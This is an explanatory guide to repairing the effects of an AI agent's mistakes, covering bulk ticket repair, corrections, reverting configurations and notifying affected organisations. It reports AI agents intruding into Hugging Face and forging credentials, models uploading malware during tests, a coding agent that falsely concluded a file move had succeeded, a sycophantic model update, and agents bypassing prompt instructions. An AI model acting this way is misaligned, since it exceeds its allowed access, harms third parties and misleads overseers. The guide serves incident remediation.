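A program should reopen only the tickets that nobody has touched since the agent did. Staff should read the rest, because a customer may have replied angrily or a colleague may already have passed the ticket to a specialist.

An automation may also solve a reopened ticket again. GitLab's *Zendesk Ticket Basics* describes a tag, "skip_autosolve", that the company's support staff can add to prevent this.

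### Suppressing notifications during a bulk repair

Reopening 300 tickets could send 900 emails if each ticket has a customer, an assignee and a manager who receive updates. Zendesk's standard triggers notify staff when a ticket reopens and customers when someone comments on it. Switching off all these triggers is too broad a fix, because Zendesk warns that customers would stop receiving email updates, which would include updates on unrelated tickets.

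A trigger can instead exclude bulk updates. Zendesk's *Why isn't my trigger running when I mass update tickets?* explains that the software records these as updates from the API, so a trigger that excludes API updates won't run. But this condition would also suppress notifications for legitimate API updates from other programs.

A tag is more precise. Staff add one, such as "monday-repair", in the same update that reopens the ticket, and every notification trigger excludes tickets with that tag. They have to remove it afterwards, or the customer will miss later updates too. Keepit's *Restore a Zendesk ticket* describes a similar tag for tickets restored from the company's backups.

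In Jira Service Management Cloud, the person making a bulk change can untick "Send mail for this update". Ordinary service staff can't do this by default, according to Atlassian's *Editing multiple work items at the same time*, so a project administrator should run the repair. Each bulk change can cover at most 1,000 items.

In Jira Data Center, the version that firms run on their own servers, some bulk changes may still email customers. Atlassian's *Editing multiple issues at the same time* suggests that an administrator switch off outgoing mail during the change and switch it back on afterwards. This also stops Jira's other emails, so it is best done at a quiet hour, with a named person responsible for switching the mail back on.

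These settings may not stop every email. Add-ons and automation rules can send their own emails even when Jira's notifications are off, as Atlassian's *Jira still sends emails although outgoing mail is disabled* explains. Atlassian's bug report *Jira bulk operation is incorrectly triggering notification events* describes bulk changes to the "Parent" field that triggered emails even though Jira's confirmation screen indicated that none would be sent. An older Atlassian report, *Bulk operations send notifications to customers*, describes the same failure with emails to customers, which Atlassian said it would fix in the release that accompanied Jira 7.4.

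Connected apps and chat tools may react too. In *Jira Cloud*, fboucquez, who develops a Jira add-on, complained that the add-on received a separate event for every item in a bulk change, with nothing to show that the user had turned off email. YouTrack has an "Apply without notifications" option, but a customer reports in JetBrains' *Bulk Update Slack Notifications* that a custom script still posted to Slack.

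Before repairing 300 tickets, staff should therefore try the repair on one that belongs to an employee, with the usual apps connected. They should wait several minutes, then check the employee's inbox, the chat channels and the outgoing mail log. They would have little time to catch a mistake in a full run, because Jira's server versions send everything in the mail queue once a minute by default, according to Atlassian's *Troubleshooting slow/stuck notification issues in Jira/Service Management Server/Data Center*.

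### Cancelling, recalling and deleting messages

Staff can fully undo a message only by cancelling it before it leaves. Waiting messages may be in the harness, the helpdesk, the mail server or a marketing tool, so an engineer has to check all four. The engineer should pause each queue and use the identifiers in the action record to delete only the agent's messages, because the queue may also contain invoices and password resets. Gmail's "Undo Send" delays a message for up to 30 seconds, which is rarely long enough for anyone to notice an agent's mistake. A firm that wants more time has to build in a longer delay.

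Once delivered, an email is on the recipient's mail server, where the sender has no right to delete it. Recall is therefore useful mainly within one organisation, whose administrators control both mailboxes. Outlook's recall feature, for example, doesn't work on messages sent to another company. Even within one organisation, a colleague may have seen a preview on her phone before the recall, and as Vanlightly points out in *Remediation*, a recipient can't unread an email. A mail rule may also have forwarded the message, and the archive may have kept a copy.

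Chat gives the firm more control, because everyone in a channel normally reads the same stored message. Deleting it keeps people who haven't seen it from reading it in the channel, but doesn't remove copies in email notifications, exports or the records of connected apps. If the channel includes people from another company, that company may keep its own copy.

Deletion can also confuse people. If colleagues have replied to the agent's message, deleting it leaves their replies without context, and anyone who acted on it may never learn that it was wrong. It is usually better to add a correction at the top of the message and post a reply to alert those who have read it. If the message contains a password or personal data, staff should delete it at once, and change the password in case somebody has copied it.

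### When to send a correction

A firm should send a correction, even if doing so is embarrassing, when someone could lose money, miss a deadline or give up a right by relying on the original message.

A correction isn't worth sending when the mistake was harmless, such as a duplicate thank-you email. It may also be unnecessary if staff have already spoken to the customer, because a further message might make her think something else has gone wrong. Sending a correction to everyone on a list, without checking who received the original, can do harm. A customer who never received the false notice that her account was closing would first learn of it from the correction, and might worry or suspect fraud.

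If the agent has sent one customer's invoices to another, a correction that quotes the original message would disclose them a second time. The firm should instead send the recipient a short request to delete the message and confirm that she hasn't passed it on. It may also need to warn the customer whose invoices they are, in a separate message. Under EU and UK data-protection law, the firm may have to report the breach to a regulator within 72 hours and, if the risk to the people affected is high, tell them too. The firm should get legal advice before it sends the first message.

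### What a good correction contains

For the customer whose ticket the agent closed and whose payment reminders it switched off, the firm could write:

> **Correction to our email of Saturday about ticket 48213**
>
> On Saturday we wrongly told you that we had fixed the problem in ticket 48213. Our automated support system had closed the ticket by mistake and switched off the payment reminders in your account.
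>
> We switched the reminders back on this morning and checked that they work. One reminder, due on Sunday, did not go out. We have not sent it, in case you have already contacted your client, but we can if you reply to this email.
>
> Your ticket is open again, and Priya Shah will answer it by 3 p.m. today. If you forwarded Saturday's email to anyone, could you please forward this one too? We are sorry for the mistake.

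The subject line and first sentence identify the earlier message, so the customer knows which email was wrong. The correction tells her what is true now, including what the firm hasn't repaired. It leaves the decision about the late reminder to her because only she knows whether she has called her client. It contains no link and doesn't ask her to log in, since an unexpected email that does either looks like phishing. The firm can't trace the people who received a copy of the earlier email, so asking her to forward the correction is its best chance of reaching them.

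The firm should send the correction from the same address as the original and confirm that it has gone out. In Jira Service Management, staff should post the correction as a new public reply rather than draft it as an internal comment and then make that comment public. According to Atlassian's *Customers not receiving email notification when changing internal comment to public comment*, the customer gets no email when a comment is changed this way and will see it only if she opens the request in the customer portal.

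### Reverting configurations

If the agent edited a configuration file kept in a version-control system such as Git, an engineer can see what it changed. Running "git revert" undoes a chosen commit by adding a new one, and keeps any commits colleagues have made since. Running "git reset" moves the project back to an earlier point, which can drop those later commits from the project's history.

Resetting can also lose the record of a merge. Waghmare and Sufi used the documented undo, a soft reset, on commits that completed a merge of two branches. In both tests, it restored the branch and the files but lost the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress. Git would then record the next commit as an ordinary change, with no sign that the branches had been combined, so a later merge could bring back conflicts that someone had already resolved.

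Reverting a configuration file doesn't change the running system until somebody deploys it, and some programs also need a restart because they read their settings only when they start. The engineer should therefore check the value the running program uses, not just the one in the file.

The live system may also contain changes that nobody recorded in version control. Suppose an engineer gave a struggling server more memory through the cloud provider's console on Sunday night. Deploying Friday's file to undo the agent's work would remove that memory. Tools such as Terraform, which set up cloud services from files, can list the differences between the files and the live system. Whoever deploys the file should first review that list and add any changes worth keeping.

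Settings in an administration panel are often not stored in a file, so the old values may exist only in the panel's audit log or in the copy the harness made before the change.

### Access rights that someone has used

Withdrawing a permission doesn't undo what somebody did with it. Suppose the agent made a contractor an administrator on Saturday, and on Monday an engineer removes her administrator rights and ends her open sessions. The engineer still has to search the logs for everything her account did in between, because an administrator can create accounts and keys that keep working after she loses her own rights. She may also have opened customer records, believing she was meant to see them.

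If reliable logs show that nobody used the permission, removing it completes the repair. If the system doesn't log what people read, the engineer can't rule out that someone used the permission and should record the exposure as unknown.

Restoring a permission that the agent removed also requires a check. Since the agent removed it, the employee may have changed jobs, or a manager may have decided that she shouldn't have it.

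### Caches and effects while the setting was live

A cache stores temporary copies of values so that a program doesn't have to fetch them every time. After an engineer corrects a setting, caches may still supply the wrong value until their copies expire. The engineer should clear the caches only after correcting the setting, because a cache cleared earlier can refill with the wrong value.

The firm can't clear other people's caches. If the agent changed a DNS record, which directs visitors to the firm's server, internet providers may have stored the wrong address. If the record has a lifetime of 24 hours, some customers could keep going to the wrong server for up to a day after the firm corrects it.

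Restoring a setting also doesn't undo what the system did while the setting was wrong. Suppose the agent changed the VAT rate on the firm's own invoices from 20% to zero at 9 a.m. on Saturday, and an engineer corrected it at 9 a.m. on Monday. If the invoicing program caches the rate for an hour, the firm has to check 49 hours of invoices, not 48. At two invoices an hour, each for £500 before tax, it would have 98 wrong invoices and £9,800 of missing VAT. The customers already have copies, so the firm has to issue corrected invoices instead of just editing the originals.

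Other systems may have copied the wrong values. A sales report that ran on Sunday night would still contain the 0% invoices on Monday. Vanlightly recommends keeping records that programs can add to but not change or delete, so that a firm retracts an error by publishing a corrected entry. This works if the programs that read the records also read the corrections. The firm should run the report again and tell whoever received the first version.

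Some settings destroy data while they are in effect. If the agent cut the firm's log retention period from 90 days to seven, an overnight job might delete 83 days of logs, and changing the setting back would not recover them. Engineers should correct retention and deletion settings before any others.

### A worked example with 500 actions

Suppose a company that leases office printers uses an agent for customer support. All the numbers in this example are invented. On Saturday the agent misreads a notice about one discontinued printer and concludes that the company no longer supports any of them. Staff stop it at 8:30 on Monday morning. By then it has taken 500 wrong actions:

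- It marked 300 tickets as solved.
- It submitted 160 emails telling customers that support had ended.
- It changed 40 settings that control which team receives a customer's new tickets.

An engineer compares the action record with the current state of each system. Nobody has touched 240 of the tickets since the agent did, but the other 60 contain new replies or changes by staff. The mail system has delivered 135 emails and is holding 25 until 10 a.m. Thirty-six of the settings are still as the agent left them, and none of the customers who have those settings has opened a ticket since. Staff have changed the other four.

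| | Restored | Compensated | Merged by hand | Only corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 0 | 240 | 60 | 0 | 300 |
| Emails | 25 | 0 | 0 | 135 | 160 |
| Settings | 36 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| **Total** | **61** | **240** | **64** | **135** | **500** |

The 25 cancelled emails count as restored because no customer saw them. The 36 settings also count, but only because they had no effect while they were wrong. If new tickets from three of those customers had gone to the wrong team, staff would have to move the tickets and apologise for the delay. The totals would then be 58 restored and 243 compensated.

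Reopening the 240 untouched tickets is compensation, because the false closures stay in their history and the customers have lost a weekend. The 64 items in the third column need a person to combine the correct earlier state with the later changes. For example, if a customer has replied that she is switching suppliers, reopening her ticket isn't enough, and someone should call her. Nobody can take back the 135 delivered emails.

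Only 61 of the 500 actions, about 12%, end up as if the agent had never taken them. A manager who announced that the company had "rolled back all 500" would mislead account managers into expecting no complaints from the customers who received those emails.

The order of work follows from the deadlines and from which repairs depend on others:

1. Disconnect whatever starts the agent, switch off the automation that closes solved tickets, and save copies of all three systems.
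2. Pause the mail queue before 10 a.m., delete the 25 emails and restart the queue.
3. Put back the 36 settings, using an update that fails if anyone has changed the setting since, and settle the other four by hand. This comes before the tickets because a reopened ticket might otherwise go to the wrong team.
4. Reopen the untouched tickets with notifications suppressed, starting with one, then ten, then the remaining 229.
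5. Send the corrections while other staff work through the 60 changed tickets.
6. Remove the tag that suppressed notifications, and restart the closing automation after checking that no wrongly solved tickets remain.

Staff can send the corrections before they fix the 60 changed tickets, because it is already true that support has not ended. Customers who have to renew or cancel a lease this week should get theirs first. Fifteen customers got two false emails each, so 120 corrections will cover all 135 emails. If a third of the 120 customers reply and each answer takes five minutes, staff will need more than three hours to answer them. Sending the corrections in batches will keep the replies manageable. The 64 items that need merging will take about six and a half hours at six minutes each, so two people could finish them in an afternoon.

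A program can confirm that all 240 tickets are open again, but not that each conversation makes sense, so a person should read 30 of the tickets, chosen at random. If 24 of the 240 had a problem, the chance of the sample missing all of them would be about 3%. The outgoing mail log should show 120 corrections and no automatic messages about the reopened tickets. To check the settings, staff can create test tickets for several of the customers and see which team receives each one.

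These checks should look for the result the company wants, not just for the absence of the old state. Vanlightly describes how Google's coding agent Gemini CLI lost a user's files. The agent tried to create a folder and didn't notice that the command had failed. It then moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. It checked only that the original folder was empty and concluded that the move had succeeded. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it kept looking for files that no longer existed. Vanlightly doubts that such an agent should attempt a repair.

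Staff should repeat the ticket check on Tuesday, in case an automation has solved some of the tickets again. They should check once more after the closing automation has been running for four days. Any ticket they missed would by then have closed permanently, and its customer would need a follow-up.

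## Repairing effects in systems that belong to others

The printer company could reopen its tickets and reset its settings because it ran the helpdesk. But agents often have access to systems that someone else runs. Suppose a dental practice, one of the invoicing firm's customers, has connected its accounting program to the firm's service. Over the weekend, the support agent responded to the practice's complaints about late payment by marking 14 unpaid invoices as paid in the practice's ledger.

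The firm's key to the ledger may still work on Monday, but it would be a mistake for an engineer to use it to change the 14 invoices back without telling anyone. The practice never agreed to let the firm repair its accounts, its bookkeeper may have corrected some of the invoices already, and a second set of unexplained changes would confuse anyone who investigates. However, the practice may not know that anything is wrong, because a paid invoice gives it no reason to look, so the firm has to tell the practice before the repair can start.

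### How Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their investigations

The best-documented clean-up across two companies followed the July intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face could see an intruder but didn't know whose it was, and OpenAI had the agents' records but didn't know they had broken into Hugging Face. The dates below come from Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's technical report and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises Hugging Face's later, longer report.

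| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Cuts off the agents' network access; the last recovered action is at 14:14 UTC | Unaware |
| 16 | Discloses the intrusion and says it has revoked credentials and rebuilt machines | Learns of the intrusion |
| 17 | Receives a query from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | | Gets an alert about its own systems at 12:03 UTC and starts stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
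| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two credentials OpenAI found | Reports the credentials and realises that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 | | Discloses its role |
| 23 | | Reports that it has shut down all work using the model family mainly responsible |
| 27 | Publishes its technical timeline | |
| 29 | | Finds and shuts down one more version from that family |

OpenAI's alert came almost six days after the last action at Hugging Face, and it concerned activity inside OpenAI. The stolen credentials connected the two investigations only because OpenAI reported them on the day it found them, before it knew how its agents had obtained them. Hugging Face also recognised the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account from its own investigation. If OpenAI had waited until it understood the whole incident, the investigations might have stayed separate for longer.

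### What Hugging Face had to examine

Hugging Face grouped the roughly 17,600 actions it recovered into about 6,280 clusters, according to the summary quoted by Schneier on Security. By noze's count, 7,677 of the actions, or 44%, took place on 11 July. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. A failed action usually leaves nothing to repair, but someone still has to confirm that it failed.

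Sources count the affected machines differently. OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 "workers", the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face, while noze describes a foothold on eleven machines. Both counts may be right, since several workers can run on one machine. The agents also reached 181 devices through Hugging Face's private network. They may not have changed every device they reached, but Hugging Face couldn't rule one out without some kind of check.

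Some of the evidence was misleading. The agents left pieces of code from their test exercises on Hugging Face's machines, and these looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's access. The agents also filled logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a reprint of an article from The Register.

OpenAI could have helped with this, because it had the test exercises and the agents' transcripts. A list of fingerprints for the harmless test files would have let Hugging Face identify exact copies in minutes. But by the time the companies were talking, Hugging Face had already rebuilt the machines it knew were compromised.

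### Who replaces which credentials

Only whoever issued a credential, or an account holder with the right permissions, can cancel it. The agents collected credentials with several different owners:

| What the agents obtained | Who has to act | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's own cloud, database and private-network credentials | Hugging Face | Cancel and replace them |
| Dozens of keys for outside services, stored in Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, at each service | Create a new key, switch to it and delete the old one |
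| Fourteen users' tokens, found in a public dataset | The users or Hugging Face | Cancel the tokens and review what each account did |
| A key that Hugging Face used to sign tokens | Hugging Face | Replace the key and reject every token signed with the old one |
| Credentials for OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI | Cancel and replace them |

The signing key needs particular care because anyone who has it can make new tokens that look genuine, even after existing ones are cancelled. OpenAI confirms that an agent downloaded a private 731 MB file with a token forged in this way.

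Hugging Face couldn't rely on its logs for a complete list of stolen secrets. The agents had compressed and scrambled much of what they sent, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the data, according to noze. A company that replaced only the credentials found in the first search would have left the other three quarters working. Replacing every credential that a compromised machine could read is safer. According to its disclosure, Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and then began a broader replacement as a precaution.

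Agents posted live Hugging Face credentials to their shared message board on 11 July, and OpenAI didn't disable the 311 software repositories used for the board until 20 July. Hugging Face couldn't delete the posted credentials, but it could make them useless by cancelling them.

### When rebuilding is safer than repairing

Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) says that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, which are saved copies of a machine's software from a trusted source. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, attributes the figure to Hugging Face in an article for SANS and says that the team involved reviewed the document. Red Sky Alliance repeats the figure from the post-mortem, so it isn't independent confirmation. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July says only that the company rebuilt the compromised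 machines.

The one-third figure is credible as a rough indication of scale, but neither Lee nor Red Sky Alliance explains whether it refers to machines, clusters or computing capacity. Hugging Face rebuilt any system it was unsure about, so the figure doesn't mean that the agents had compromised a third of the company.

The reason to rebuild machines rather than repair them is that they all have to be clean at once. Suppose engineers inspect and repair 41 machines, and each repair has an independent 1% chance of missing a hidden way in. The chance that at least one machine stays compromised is 1 − 0.99^41, or about 34%, and one may be enough for an intruder to spread again. Rebuilding from clean images lets engineers trust a machine without working out everything that happened on it.

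Rebuilding is therefore better when an agent had full control of a machine, when nobody can tell its leftovers from real malware, or when the logs are incomplete. It is much easier if the company already routinely replaces machines from fixed images. The post-mortem lists this practice, known as immutable infrastructure, among the measures that worked, along with replacing credentials in bulk. Repair is better when the agent could change only specific items and a reliable log shows which ones it changed. The dental practice should correct its 14 invoices and leave the rest of its accounting system alone.

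A rebuild can also fail. On 6 July, OpenAI brought a rebuilt software repository online after its agents had taken over the old one, and by 13 July agents had forged administrator credentials for the new one. Before putting a rebuilt machine back into service, the owner has to close the flaw that let the agent in and replace any keys the old machine held. The owner also has to check any data copied from the old machine, since a file or a scheduled job can bring the problem back. The owner should copy the old machine's disk before wiping it.

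### What the two reports leave in doubt

The companies' accounts differ on whether the agents changed Hugging Face's source code. OpenAI reports that the agents modified a private repository, opened a draft request to merge the change and set off an automated job. The request was closed, the branch was deleted and nothing was released. According to noze, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had write access, but its review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes.

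Perhaps Hugging Face was describing what remained after the deletion. Either way, an owner who inspects only the current state of a repository can miss a change that someone made and then removed. The evidence about the published software is stronger, because Hugging Face checked its packages and container images against the expected fingerprints and they matched.

Statements about stolen data also need careful reading. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test exercises. That statement doesn't cover the company's own material, and OpenAI says its agents downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face also used network records to rule out bulk copying from one internal database, but the finding applies only to that database.

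noze dates the agents' first commands with full control of an outside machine to 04:01 UTC on 9 July, but the first such access OpenAI confirmed, apparently to the same machine, was at 11:34. When two accounts disagree, the owner's search should start from the earlier time, since starting from the later one here would miss more than seven hours of activity.

### A package on 15 outside systems

An agent's operator may not know the owners of an affected system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In one incident, a model wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python packages. The package ran on 15 real systems before the registry's automated defences removed it, according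 to AI Incident Database's *Anthropic's Claude breached 3 orgs, uploaded PyPI malware during tests* (2026), which reproduces a BleepingComputer article.

Removing a package from a registry prevents new downloads but doesn't uninstall it anywhere. Some companies also keep private copies of packages, so another employee could install it later from one of those. The owner of each of the 15 systems has to remove the package, replace any credentials it could have read, and rebuild the machine if the package ran with broad permissions. Anthropic can't do this for them and may not be able to identify them all, since a download record may show only a network address.

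Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing its own records of 141,006 evaluation runs, six of which had affected outside organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is about one run in 23,500. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions, so an operator that waited for complaints would probably have missed them.

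The security vendor Rescana says Anthropic began its review on 23 July, confirmed the incidents on 24 July and sent notices on 27 July. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation when it published its findings on 30 July. The notices went out three days after confirmation, which is reasonably quick, but at least 88 days after the earliest incident, which was in April. An organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days would have had no record of that incident left to examine.

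### Files opened on a Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents also reportedly opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of this weeks after OpenAI did. If the agents only read the files, no records need restoring. But late notice delays the owner in closing the security gap, checking whether anyone else used it and deciding whether to warn people.

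An operator's delay in telling a system's owner about a breach adds to any delay by the owner in reporting it. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* covers an audit of the agency that administers Medicare. The agency reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, 117 of them at least 50 days after it learned of the breach. The audit didn't concern OpenAI's agents, but if an operator took three weeks to tell an agency about a breach and the agency then took 50 days to report it, the regulator would hear about it 71 days after the operator did.

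### Whom to notify and what to hand over

The owner of the affected system should hear first, on the day the operator has good reason to believe that its agent was there. The operator may also need to contact:

- the holder of any account the agent used, through the hosting platform if the operator doesn't know who that is
- the platform itself, which can suspend the account and preserve its logs
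- the maker of any software whose flaw the agent used, as OpenAI did with the software company JFrog
- regulators or the police, depending on the data and the country

The platform and its customer need separate notices, because the customer can be affected even when the platform is not. In the July incident, agents took control of a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service. Modal confirmed that its own platform was unaffected.

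Someone needs the authority to send these notices without waiting for a committee. OpenAI says it is now clarifying who decides on notifying affected parties and who approves restoring stopped systems. An operator should settle this before an incident and keep contact details for every organisation whose systems its agents can reach.

For the dental practice, the invoicing firm could write:

> **Our support system changed your accounts by mistake**
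>
> Between 09:12 on Saturday and 17:40 on Sunday (UTC), our automated support system marked 14 unpaid invoices in your accounting program as paid. The attached list shows each invoice, its previous status and the time of the change. We have stopped the system and will not use its access to your accounts again. Please remove "Invoice Sync" from your program's list of connected apps to cancel that access completely. Before you correct anything, please save the program's activity log. The system could also have read your suppliers' bank details. Our records do not show that it did, but your log may be more complete. We have not tried to correct the invoices, because your bookkeeper may already have changed some of them. Priya Shah can go through the list with you today if you call her on the support number in your contract. We are sorry for the mistake.

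The notice separates what the firm knows from what it infers, and covers both what the agent changed and what it could have read. It doesn't include the key, because email isn't a safe way to send a secret. The phone call matters too, because an intruder may be able to read written messages. OpenAI's agents, for example, obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging service, so they might have read anything responders wrote there about the incident.

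After a serious intrusion, the operator should send the system's owner a letter along with the relevant part of the agent's action record, the network addresses and account names the agent used, any code it left behind, the keys to anything it encrypted, and the location of every copy it made. The operator must first remove any secrets belonging to other companies from the logs. The owner should check what it receives against its own records, because the operator may have missed something or may want to play down the incident.

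### Disclosure that nobody can reverse

If the agent has copied private information, the operator should seal one copy as evidence for as long as the owner or the law requires, and delete the others. It also has to keep the agent's transcripts out of training data for new models, because the transcripts may contain the private information. The operator can confirm these steps in writing, but it can't promise that no other copy exists. For example, OpenAI's agents put some of the private data they took from Hugging Face into public datasets and results pages, where strangers could have downloaded it.

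The owner's best response is to make the information less useful. This works very well for a password, because changing it makes the old one worthless. It works partly for source code. The owner can't make the code secret again, but engineers can search its full history for keys and fix weaknesses that a reader might exploit. For test solutions, such as those OpenAI's agents were looking for, the test's maintainers can replace the exposed problems or stop treating high scores on them as evidence of skill.

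Medical and financial details are the hardest case, because a patient can't change her diagnosis. The owner can only tell her what the agent read, who may have a copy and what she can do to protect herself. Under EU and UK law, the owner normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to report it to the regulator. If the operator notifies the owner late, the owner may still meet that deadline, even though the patient has waited weeks longer for a warning.

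## Retiring a behaviour while the agent stays in use

An agent that has done some damage may still be worth keeping. Suppose an online retailer's support agent answers 10,000 customer messages a day. It does this well, but it sometimes refunds customers who only asked where their parcel was. The retailer wants to stop these refunds but keep using the agent.

### Where a behaviour resides

The refunds could come from any of seven places, and they often come from several at once. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model in every conversation.

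| Where the behaviour resides | How to remove it | What can persist | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | Withdraw the agent's access to the refund tool | Other ways to give money away, such as vouchers | Attempt a refund on a test account with the agent's own credentials |
| System prompt | Delete whatever encourages refunds and state the new rule | Conversations that began under the old prompt | Read the full text that the model receives in a new conversation |
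| Instruction files | Correct the file at its source | Copies in other folders | Search every folder the agent can read |
| Memory | Delete the note and anything derived from it | Summaries and learned routines | Compare runs with and without the memory |
| Trained weights | Retrain the model or choose another | A tendency that the tests don't bring out | Run many realistic tests |
| Other agents' instructions | Correct those too | Requests already in a queue | Look for refunds under every agent's identity |
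| Staff routines | Tell staff and rewrite their procedures | Saved replies that promise a refund | Compare the number of manual refunds before and after |

To find the source, an engineer can collect 50 messages that led to refunds nobody asked for and run them through a test copy of the agent that can't move real money. She then repeats the runs, removing one possible source at a time. If the refunds stop when the agent's memory is empty, the memory is probably part of the cause. Each message needs several runs because the agent's responses vary.

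OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* includes a prompt that gives engineers a quicker way to start looking for the instruction behind a behaviour. It tells the model to name the file that made it pause or depart from the user's intent, quote the instruction, and separate what the file requires from the model's own interpretation. The model's answer may be wrong, so the engineer should check it by removing the file and running the messages again.

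### Why removing a permission is firmer than a prohibition

If the retailer withdraws the refund permission, the payment system rejects the agent's refunds whatever the model outputs. A prompt instruction forbidding refunds is weaker because it is only part of the model's input, and the model may not follow it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass such instructions to achieve their objectives.

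The agencies give the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, even though the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. An instruction to protect the logs might have helped, but removing the agent's write access to them would have prevented the deletion.

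However, withdrawing the refund tool doesn't stop the agent from telling a customer that her money is on its way. So the retailer also needs the prohibition and an instruction on what to do instead, such as passing refund requests to staff. It should check every other tool that can give money away, including those for vouchers, credits and price changes. Any program that stores permission decisions at start-up will need a restart.

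The main drawback is that the agent can no longer issue the refunds customers do ask for. If there are 200 of these a day and staff spend three minutes on each, the retailer needs ten extra hours of work a day.

A narrower rule would avoid much of this. The payment system could allow a refund only when the customer has submitted a refund form, which the agent must not be able to fill in. Someone has to write and test that rule, and customers who ask by email will have to use the form instead. The retailer should withdraw the permission completely at first, then grant a narrower one once the rule works.

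### Correcting instructions and memory

An edit to the system prompt may apply only to new conversations, so the harness should end or restart the old ones. Copies of the agent may also have their own prompts. The engineer should therefore read what each copy sends to the model, not just the file she edited.

Instruction files are easier to miss. Many agents read files such as AGENTS.md, which describes how to work on a project, or "skills", which are instructions for particular tasks. A skill for handling complaints might tell the agent to "make it right without being asked", even though nobody wrote that with refunds in mind. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to such files than its earlier models and strongly recommends auditing them. A sentence that had no visible effect for a year could therefore start to affect the agent's behaviour when the retailer changes models.

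Deleting a bad note from the agent's memory may not be enough. Ding and colleagues point out that information from a deleted record can remain in material derived from it, and that an old summary can override fresh evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily. An agent may also turn one successful episode into a routine and repeat it where it doesn't fit. If a refund once calmed an angry customer, the agent might have saved "refund first" as a general method. When nobody can trace what came from the original note, it is safer to start with an empty memory and copy back only the entries that a person has read.

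### Other agents and staff

The retailer may have a second agent that handles complaints and can issue refunds itself. If the support agent writes "this customer is owed a refund" and the complaints agent acts on it, withdrawing the support agent's permission to issue refunds won't stop them. The payment log will only show the complaints agent's name instead. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar dependence in purchasing, where other agents come to rely on one agent's outputs and trust its actions implicitly.

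The engineer should search the other agents' instructions for references to the support agent and to refunds. The complaints agent should check a customer's request in the original message rather than rely on another agent's description of it.

Staff may have adapted to the behaviour too. They may have stopped chasing late parcels because the agent refunds the customer anyway, or they may use a saved reply that says "you will receive a refund automatically". Once the refunds stop, these customers get neither a parcel nor their money. An employee trying to help may then issue the refunds by hand or ask an administrator to restore the permission. The retailer should tell staff when the change takes effect and what to do about late parcels after that. Someone should also ask them a week later how they are handling late parcels, since a written procedure won't show a workaround.

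### Returning to a known-good version

If the refunds began after a recent change, the retailer may prefer to restore the version from before it. That version is more than an old prompt. The retailer has to save these parts together:

- the exact model version and its settings, such as how much it reasons before answering
- the system prompt and instruction files
- the tools, their descriptions and the agent's permissions
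- the harness's code
- the memory, or a note that the agent started without one
- the tests that the version passed, with their results

OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* lists things that developers forget to update when they change the model's name in their code, including allowlists, capability flags and tests. These omissions can matter for safety. For example, if the harness applies its refund rule only to models on a list, the rule may not cover a new model that nobody added.

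The retailer should keep its own copies of its prompts and tests. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its stored prompts, Agent Builder and evaluation dashboard. A firm that kept its only copies there could lose both a prompt it knew worked and the tests that showed it worked.

Running an old prompt on a new model creates a new system, because the prompt's effect depends on how the model interprets it. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* recommends changing only the model's name when the prompts are short, explicit and limited to one task, but not when the work involves heavy tool use, several agents or long tasks. OpenAI also warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask questions where earlier models made assumptions, and may delegate less than the developer wants.

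Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* is more reassuring, saying that the model performs well on prompts written for Sonnet 4.6, though some behaviours need adjustment. That may well be true for most of the retailer's 10,000 messages, but the agent could still start refunding people again, so test results from the old model don't carry over to the new one.

Restoring an old version also brings back its permissions. If last month's version could issue refunds and the current one can't, the retailer should restore everything except that permission and test the combination before using it. An engineer must keep the restored agent from repeating work that is missing from its restored memory.

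### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt first was sensible because it was a quick, partial remedy, and the full remedy of restoring the old model needed care to avoid further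 faults.

OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include an evaluation for sycophancy, and it released the update.

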